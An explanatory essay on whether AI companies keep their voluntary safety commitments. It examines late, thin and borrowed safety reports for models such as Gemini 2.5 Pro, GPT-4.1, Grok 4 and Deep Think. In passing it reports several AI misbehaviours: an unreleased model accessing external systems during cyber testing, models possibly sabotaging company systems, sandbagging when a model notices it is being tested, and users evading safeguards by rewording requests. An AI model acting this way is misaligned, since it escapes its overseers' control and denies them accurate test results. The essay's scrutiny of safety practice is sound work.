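# Do AI companies' voluntary safety commitments reduce risk? The dispute over releasing models without full safety reports

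## What a safety report is and what the companies promised

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and there are several more in China. Their models write software, help with scientific research and carry out long tasks with little supervision, but the same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Since 2023 the companies have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for such dangers and report the results. No American law required this when they first promised it. Several models have since come out with late or sparse reports, or none at all, and people disagree about whether this shows that voluntary promises fail.

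A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release, though company and legal definitions differ. A *safety report*, which companies call a system card or model card, is the document a developer publishes about a model's dangerous abilities, the tests run on it and its safeguards. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep.

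### Frameworks, thresholds and tests

A safety report covers one model. The company judges that model by the rules in a separate document, its *safety framework*. This is a standing policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what levels trigger action and what it will then do. Each of those levels is a *capability threshold*. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, similarly describes thresholds as the point at which a model's capabilities "may require additional scrutiny and/or safeguards".

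OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

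Anthropic words the risk thresholds that its own models have to stay under. One covers models that could help make new biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In April 2026 it applied to any model able to "significantly help" a team that had some resources and expert backing. Anthropic conceded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that, on a very literal reading, this model and many others already qualified, since they make such people more productive in general. It had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and it expected to revise the wording. By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, the threshold applied only to a model that could stand in for the scarce experts themselves. A critic could say that Anthropic moved the threshold as its models approached it. Anthropic's answer,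 that the literal reading did not match the danger it was worried about, is plausible.

Companies rewrite whole frameworks too. Anthropic adopted the third version of its framework in February 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework that April to add a new kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level". In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

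Developers run *pre-deployment evaluations* to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These test for dangerous abilities or behaviour before people outside the company can use the model. Some are automated, such as those in which the model answers virology questions or tries to exploit flaws in a web browser. Others need people, as in red-teaming, where testers try to get the model to give harmful help or behave badly. In an uplift trial, participants attempt a task using the model, and the testers estimate how much it helped.

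### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic published the order of events. Anthropic began testing before training finished, using several snapshots, which are copies of a model saved during training. It also tested a version without the usual safeguards, because a model's refusals of dangerous requests can keep testers from seeing what it is able to do.

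Early signs in training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version went into *internal deployment*, meaning use inside the company that built it, on 24 February 2026. The safety report came out six weeks later, on 7 April.

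Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model for cyber abilities, weapons knowledge, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A *third-party evaluator* is an outside body that tests a model or checks the developer's tests. The red-teaming and uplift trials in biology take a long time, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot and relied on automated scores to argue that the final model had comparable abilities. That is a reasonable shortcut, but it means the experts worked with a different version of the model than users did.

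Anthropic's specialists then wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on how the new model affected the company's overall risk assessment. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to give it only to a few partners, for defensive work. The company noted that its safety framework did not require this restriction.

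At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Both companies decide internally, though outsiders may test and advise.

The order of these steps matters for the arguments about late reports. If a company uses written findings to decide whether to release a model, much of the material for a safety report exists before the release, and the company only has to edit it and choose what to disclose. Anthropic says it publishes a system card with each model release.

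### From two pages to three hundred

The name "model card" comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every released model carry a record of one to two pages. The researchers, mostly from Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. Their aim differed from that of a safety report, because they were worried about unequal performance. Commercial face recognition systems had failed far more often on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only after the systems were in use. The proposed card had nine sections, including intended uses, test data, ethical considerations and results broken down by group. One of the two worked examples was for a model that detects smiles.

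Today's reports still include the group results and the intended uses, along with much more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, is more than 300 pages long. Anthropic corrected it twice that month. The summary had described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", and one correction changed this to "very low" to match the body of the report.

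Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows what a full safety report contains. For example, Anthropic named help with biological weapons as a dangerous ability and described how it tested for it. It had set 0.80 as the score worth noting on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Biology experts who worked with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 stands for the insight of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that it should treat the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but not as a substitute for rare experts in designing new ones.

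Anthropic based its safeguards and its release decision on that judgement. The safeguards are filters that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with strict filters and offered vetted users Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters. The independent evaluator METR checked the separate question of how far the model could speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

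The term "model card" can refer to either a two-page document in the 2019 sense or a report of this kind, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities.

### What the companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to:

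1. red-team their models, inside the company and with outside experts, for risks including biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias;
2. work toward sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, for instance by paying bounties;
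5. develop watermarks or other ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and what uses suit them;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The dispute over missing reports concerns the sixth promise. The companies agreed to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", including the safety evaluations they had conducted and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. The promise has no deadline, and nobody defined "significant". It also does not cover use inside the company, because that is not a public release.

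The phrase "within scope" matters even more. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the promises explicitly targeted frontier models, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, drew attention to the same clause within three days. The text supports two readings of "current". If it means July 2023, almost every flagship model since then falls within scope. If the frontier moves as models improve, only a model that beats every rival on the day of its release falls within scope, and the company in second place does not have to publish a report.

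Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), uses a different threshold and covers models that are more powerful than the signing company's own "current most advanced model". Under that wording, a company's new flagship is covered even if rivals have more powerful models, but a smaller, cheaper model sold beside the flagship is not. Nothing in the document indicates that the first seven companies adopted the change.

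The July document's preamble is broader than its scope clause. The White House described a duty to test products before introducing them to the public and to publish the results, with no exception for models behind the frontier. Critics can therefore quote the preamble accurately, while companies can do the same with the scope clause.

The companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Some may now argue that this has happened, given the later state laws and EU code. According to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. They also did not define when a company had done enough, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to devise their own criteria to score the companies in *Do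 AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

### What they added in Seoul

The second founding promise was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations had agreed to them: all seven of the first White House signatories, Cohere and IBM from the second round, and seven newcomers (xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Chinese developers later made similar pledges at home. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, promised to assess safety before making models public, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang,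 Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. This is the strongest commitment in either agreement, and the White House text had no equivalent. But each company sets its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and assesses for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

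The companies also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of these commitments. They may hold back details that would make harm more likely or give away commercial secrets, if that cost would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under the commitments, they should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

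The Seoul commitments are wider in scope than those of July 2023. They define frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so they cover a company that has only caught up. The reporting duty is looser. The signatories affirmed public reporting on capabilities and limitations as a best practice, in words taken from the White House list, but they did not repeat the promise to publish a report for each significant release. xAI and Mistral signed in Seoul and are not among the White House signatories, so anyone who accuses either of breaking its word over a missing report has to argue from the general promise of transparency.

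### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about a missing report often combine three questions: whether the company did what it promised (*compliance*), how good its testing was, and whether anyone is safer. The first two are separate because a company can publish on time after testing poorly, or test well without publishing anything.

The case of Mythos Preview shows that whether a company kept its promises and whether risk fell can have different answers. The White House promise covers public releases, so Anthropic arguably owed no report on a model that it gave only to selected partners, but it published one of more than 200 pages. In it the company admitted finding oversights, late in its evaluation, that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. Keeping the model off general sale was the step that most plausibly protected the public, and Anthropic's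 own framework did not require it. Whether risk fell depends on the comparison. It was probably lower than if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone, but Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as higher than for its earlier models, though still very low. Its staff had already been using versions of the model for six weeks when it published that rating.

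## When a model counts as released without a full safety report

Critics who say a company released a model without a safety report can mean any of four things. The report may be *absent*, meaning the company has published no results of dangerous-capability tests for that model. It may be *late*, published only after people outside the company could use the model. It may be *thin*, with too little information for a reader to check the company's judgement. Or it may be *borrowed*, relying on tests the company ran on a different, usually earlier, model. A single release can have several of these faults.

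The faults have different implications for risk. A company that publishes its report late may have tested the model thoroughly and been slow to write up the results. If it relies on a report written for another model, it may never have tested the one it is selling.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late report and a thin one

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. It called the model a preview, but told customers that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, told Fortune magazine that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the report had still not been published.

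The card came out in mid-April, three weeks after the launch, and was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports his complaint that it left out key results, such as those of red-teaming for bioweapon instructions. Bankston thought Google might not have finished its testing, or might have a new policy of holding back results until all its users had the model.

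Google's wording fits the second explanation fairly well. Google wrote in the May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next one would follow general availability. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), appeared in late June, about three months after the public first got access to the model.

Critics cited the White House and Seoul commitments, along with a code of conduct that the G7 countries issued in October 2023. Under the G7 code, Google had promised to report publicly on its advanced systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of its rivals, so the White House promise probably covered the model on either reading of its scope clause. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate". It could also point out that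 the White House promise has no deadline.

The argument went on into the summer. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, they based the accusation on the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about outside testing, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had taken part. They asked Google to do three things:

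- treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it;
- publish safety evaluations on a set timeline for every release;
- name the outside testers and give the exact dates of their tests.

Google answered in August that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. In April its spokesperson had not said whether the institute had tested the model. The August statement gave no dates, so it left unclear whether that testing came before or after the public release. If Google's account is right, the testing may have been sound, and the fault was in how little the company told the public and how late.

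### Deep Research and GPT-4.1: one late, one absent

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, in early February 2025 and published its system card later that month. Bankston counted such delays as failures to keep the White House and G7 promises. This is the simplest of the cases, since the only complaint Nolan and Kahn report about the card is that it came weeks after the product. They report no explanation from OpenAI.

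GPT-4.1 is a harder case. OpenAI released it in mid-April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which came out the same week with a safety report, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than the older GPT-4o. In testing GPT-4o, OpenAI had found certain risks and judged them to be below its threshold for considering the model unsafe to release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

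OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a full safety report. This broke its White House commitment if the frontier in that text means the most capable models as of July 2023, but probably did not if the frontier moves as newer models are released.

### Grok 4: absent in July, late by August

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. The company did not respond when Fortune asked whether one existed or was coming, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Critics relied on the Seoul commitments and on what other companies normally do.

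Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but he reasonably asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that the company had not skipped safety testing and had run evaluations for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

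Meanwhile, users found within days that the model searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said that it had investigated immediately and changed the model's instructions, and it published the details. This behaviour is much less serious than helping with a bioweapon, but a report published at launch would have shown whether xAI's tests had missed it or the company had known about it and released the model anyway.

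xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, more than a month after the release. In it xAI sorts the risks into malicious use and loss of control. Somebody who counted missing reports in July would have put Grok 4 down as absent, and somebody who counted in September would have called it late. Any such count needs a date attached.

### Deep Think: a borrowed report

Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models for especially hard problems. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to it that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of symbolic reasoning puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Deep Think supposedly ran on, had scored 31.1%.

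Google had already published a full report on that older model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory look at misalignment. But Google's framework requires it to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published new evaluations.

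Gallagher reports both of Google's replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. In its announcement, quoted by Techeconomy (2026), Google linked the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" to the previous week's Deep Think results. *Gemini update adds a new reasoning tier* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the same puzzles. Gallagher concludes that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, so people spent seven days using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.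 That seems likely, though Google's first reply contradicts it.

Some points favor Google. The 31.1% is Gemini 3 Pro's score without Deep Think, so part of the jump may come from the mode rather than a new model. Puzzle scores also don't measure danger. And the passage Gallagher quotes requires Google to run evaluations but doesn't require it to publish them, so if the additional tests took place, Google may have kept to its framework. But a score that more than doubles is hard to describe as anything other than a material increase, and outsiders had only Google's word that it had run the tests. Google had also treated the mode differently in August 2025, when it released a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for the earlier version.

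### Which excuses hold up

In these cases the companies relied on three exemptions: the release was only a preview, the model was not at the frontier, or an earlier report already covered the same underlying model. Each exemption is reasonable in some circumstances, but a company can apply it so broadly that its promise no longer commits it to anything.

Previews range from limited tests to products that any customer can buy. If a company gives an unfinished model to two hundred invited security researchers and changes it every week, a full report on each version would be out of date before anyone read it, and the researchers' findings belong in the final report anyway. But if a company sells its best model to every paying customer as a preview for eleven months, then replaces it with the next preview, it never owes a report under a rule that requires one only at general release. Gemini 2.5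 Pro was closer to the second case. Google placed some limits on what users could do, but it was also making the model widely available to American college students.

The lawmakers' definition deals with this problem by counting a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the release is called. The White House text refers to "public releases" and makes no exception for previews. Google also launched Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview, but it published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) the same month, without waiting for general release.

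The label "not a frontier model" is a poor guide to danger because it compares a model with the best one available, and a model's danger mostly doesn't depend on how good other models are. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous when it scores 60 on a scale of skill with pathogens, and the best model today scores 70. A year later, the best model scores 100 and a company releases one that scores 85. The new model is well behind the frontier, but it is more dangerous than any model on sale a year earlier.

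OpenAI's side can reasonably argue that a weaker model gives an attacker little that is new if a stronger one is already available, and that a company has only so many biology experts to do the testing. But the first argument works only if the stronger model is better at the dangerous tasks in particular and the weaker one has safeguards that are at least as good. An attacker will choose a model that scores 85 and has no filters over one that scores 100 and has strict filters. OpenAI said that o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, which does not show that either condition was met. A page or two comparing GPT-4.1 with o3 on biology and cyber tests, with a note on GPT-4.1's filters, would have helped a lot to show whether they were.

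Sharing an underlying model can be a good reason for two products to share a safety report. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Anthropic's two newest products, which differ in their safeguards, as "the same underlying model". Anthropic ran its tests of overall risk for the previous pair on Mythos, which has the looser safeguards, so the results give a rough upper limit for what the more restricted version can do.

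A company cannot reuse safety results from a weaker version of a model for a more capable one. If it tests a model that has ten seconds to answer, then sells the same model with ten hours, a web browser and the ability to try a thousand approaches at once, the old results no longer show what the model can do, even though the numbers that make it up have not changed. Even by Google's own account, Deep Think has this problem unless Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro while letting it reason as much as Deep Think does. Extra training raises a similar problem. Bankston worried that a policy of one report per family would leave out versions that Google trains further for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

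Anthropic used an earlier snapshot in the biology trials of Mythos Preview, which was a milder form of borrowing test results, and it disclosed this. Borrowing is much less of a problem when the company explains which version it tested and why the result should carry over.

### How the current reports compare

The newest reports are much fuller than most of those from early 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through Anthropic's system card for its November models section by section. The card covers biological threats, cyber abilities, malicious influence campaigns, and attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. It also includes a capabilities report by METR and an assessment of model welfare. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most of these documents, is dissatisfied with the card and, in one heading, accuses Anthropic of gaslighting people about a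 threat from autonomous models.

Anthropic's previous card, from September, includes the kind of disclosure that makes a report useful. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and explained that recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, is about 28,000 words long, according to *Model Cards*, a Free Systems website that turns these documents into trading cards. The site lists nine OpenAI cards since April 2025, including cards for most of the numbered GPT-5 updates.

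Google has changed the most. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long, while the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was six. About a dozen pages deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The report also covers outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, how well the safeguards resist attack, and whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Google concludes that the model does not significantly speed up AI research from end to end, though it is automating some parts of the work. Google also lists the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control, so critics can dispute specific points.

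Outside testing was a weak point in Google's earlier reports. When Gemini 3 came out in 2025, Mowshowitz complained that Google had not named the institutions that tested it, so nobody could ask them to confirm even the basic facts. The British lawmakers had asked Google to name its outside testers a few months earlier.

Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 drew the same criticism as Google's six-page document. Meta has since published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its newer model, Muse Spark. Free Systems also lists Meta cards for three models in August and September 2026.

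xAI has moved in the same direction. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, the company reports tests for malicious use and loss of control, then assesses the model's abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, with methods and results for each. It published another card in August for Grok 4.6.

Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek started from the lowest point. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed "None" for biological and chemical tests of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's domestic pledge required it to assess safety but not to publish the results. By August 2026 its V4-Pro model had a card, which is progress but does not show that DeepSeek published tests for dangerous abilities.

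Report length is a poor basis for ranking these companies, partly because the totals include material that has little to do with catastrophic risk, such as Anthropic's welfare assessment. Companies also divide their material differently. Anthropic puts nearly everything in one document. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, Google puts its full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards, so a reader who finds only the card will think that Google disclosed less than it did.

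The Future of Life Institute used a better method. For each risk, it recorded how many tests each company's report described, whether the report gave numerical results, and whether it compared them with the scores of people and other models. On biology and chemistry, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus did well, with more than ten evaluations and both kinds of comparison, although the relevant part was only 16 pages long.

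A report can list many tests and still leave readers unable to judge its conclusion. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, proposes that an outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. If a step is missing, the public gets only a summary of the company's opinion, however candid and detailed. By this standard, a report's length does not determine whether it counts as full.

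### The releases of autumn 2026

Most of the big releases of autumn 2026 came with reports. OpenAI published a card for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic published one for its November models within two days of their launch. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon came shortly after the model's first release. Google gave the model to a group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The safety report is dated October, and the company's post about it, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on 13 October. A short delay seems fair for this kind of limited preview, since the first users were a few selected partners.

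Two releases are less clear. xAI was selling Grok 4.7 by November, but it is unclear whether it has published a newer card than the one for Grok 4.6. The more important release is Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google opened to paying subscribers and developers on 10 November, after limiting it to selected cybersecurity defenders for nearly two weeks. It is unclear whether Google has published a separate safety report for Carbon.

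If Google hasn't published a full safety report for Carbon, it can't use two of the three exemptions. Carbon is on general sale, so it is not a preview. It is also Google's most capable model and topped a widely used index of AI performance when it first appeared, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026), so Google could hardly say that it was behind the frontier. The company would have to argue that the Argon report covers the whole Gemini 4 family, which its 2025 policy of publishing one detailed report per family would allow. That would be the wrong way round, because it would use a weaker model's report to cover a stronger one.

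## How many of the promises have been kept

The disputes over Gemini, Grok and GPT-4.1 concern a handful of releases that drew attention because something was missing, so they don't show how well companies have kept their promises overall. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on each of the White House commitments. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

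### How the White House scores work

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They took the wording from the commitments but wrote their own criteria for a pass. They marked 16 companies on each indicator, for a total of 480 marks. They relied on documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as model cards, blog posts and safety frameworks, and did not use press reports or leaks.

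Two researchers independently marked every case, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments. Another team might well have changed many marks, but hardly enough to bring Apple's score close to OpenAI's.

The "report safety evaluations" indicator is close to what people argue about when a safety report is missing. For this part of the White House promise, Wang and colleagues pass a company only if it has published evaluations aimed at severe risks, such as weapons of mass destruction or child safety. Tests for toxic or biased output are not enough.

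They then chose each company's flagship model and looked for the evidence:

- Amazon's technical report on its Nova models said that Amazon had evaluated them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so Amazon got a 1.
- Microsoft's report on Phi-4 gave safety results but none for those weapons, so Microsoft got a 0.
- Nvidia got a 0 for the same reason.
- Adobe got a 0 because the researchers found nothing relevant about its image generator, Firefly.

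A 0 can therefore mean that a company published the wrong kind of test or nothing at all. It doesn't prove that the company broke its promise, because the marking rule makes no allowance for results that the commitment lets companies withhold. Microsoft could also argue that the July 2023 scope clause didn't cover a small model like Phi-4.

A company can also pass with little evidence. Amazon passed by reporting that it had done the tests, but it failed a neighbouring indicator, which requires the results of adversarial testing, because it had described only its methods.

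### Public reporting and model security

Wang and colleagues divided the promise of public reporting into seven indicators, and the companies averaged 64% on them. That is the second-highest average of the eight commitments, but the scores varied widely across the indicators.

| What the company had to publish | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What the model can do | 16 |
| What people should not use it for | 15 |
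| Its specific limitations | 12 |
| Its intended uses | 12 |
| Its effects on societal risks such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations for severe risks | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

The average makes companies look better than they should, because it counts disclosures they have other reasons to make. A company benefits commercially from advertising what its model can do, and a list of forbidden uses protects it if a customer misuses the model. The last two rows come closest to the purpose of a safety report, and only Anthropic and OpenAI passed both. Nvidia scored higher than OpenAI on public reporting, 86% to 71%, although OpenAI had published evaluations for severe risks and Nvidia had not. OpenAI lost marks for not describing its model's limitations and appropriate uses fully enough.

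The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The figures differ because of how Palantir is scored, since Wang and colleagues did not regard it as a developer of frontier models. Palantir gets full marks by default in their table, which produces the 23%, while counting it as zero produces the 17%. Leaving it out gives about 18%, so the finding doesn't depend on this choice.

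Default marks matter more for watermarking, where the average was 92%. Companies whose flagship models make no sound or images passed automatically. The eight companies whose models do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

### Who published a safety framework

The main promise made in Seoul is much easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025. Zhang and colleagues count 20 signatories, eight of which had not published one. The eight include all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework.

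The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, but it covers only seven of the signatories. About sixteen months after the deadline, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not.

These are the clearest broken promises on record, because the signatories had agreed to produce a particular document by a particular date. A company accused of not publishing a model card, by contrast, can argue about what "significant" or "frontier" means. A company that trails its rivals might say it had no frontier model to write rules for, though having signed commitments for frontier developers weakens that excuse.

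Counting published frameworks does not measure what they promise. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger line. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026 and cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that it makes little sense for one company to stop if the others carry on. A count would include Anthropic both before and after the change.

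Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. The Chinese pledge did not require publication, so the survey doesn't measure how many developers broke it.

The effect of the frameworks is harder to measure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to BISI's summary, which has the same title, more companies now publish frameworks, but skilled attackers can often get past the current defences. Users can still obtain harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. So the spread of frameworks has not made safeguards reliable, though it may have improved them, since nobody knows how weak they would be without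 the frameworks.

### The grades of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered company documents, press reports and benchmark results, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

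| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
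| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Every company except Meta got a higher grade for information sharing than for risk assessment, and Meta got the same grade for both. The two areas have different standards, so this comparison is only rough.

 But it is what one would expect if publishing documents is easier than testing a model well.

The index grades companies on their safety practices, not on whether they kept their promises. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and no company had promised the White House that it would do either. Anthropic could have kept every promise it made and still received a C+, which means that the experts thought its practice fell well short of what it should be. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points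 out that the grades also don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

The choice of model also affects the results. The institute reports that no company ran human uplift trials on the flagship model the institute had selected, which for Anthropic was Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had run such trials for its more powerful model, Mythos Preview. The institute's statement is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Anthropic doesn't run uplift trials.

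### Disclosure and conduct

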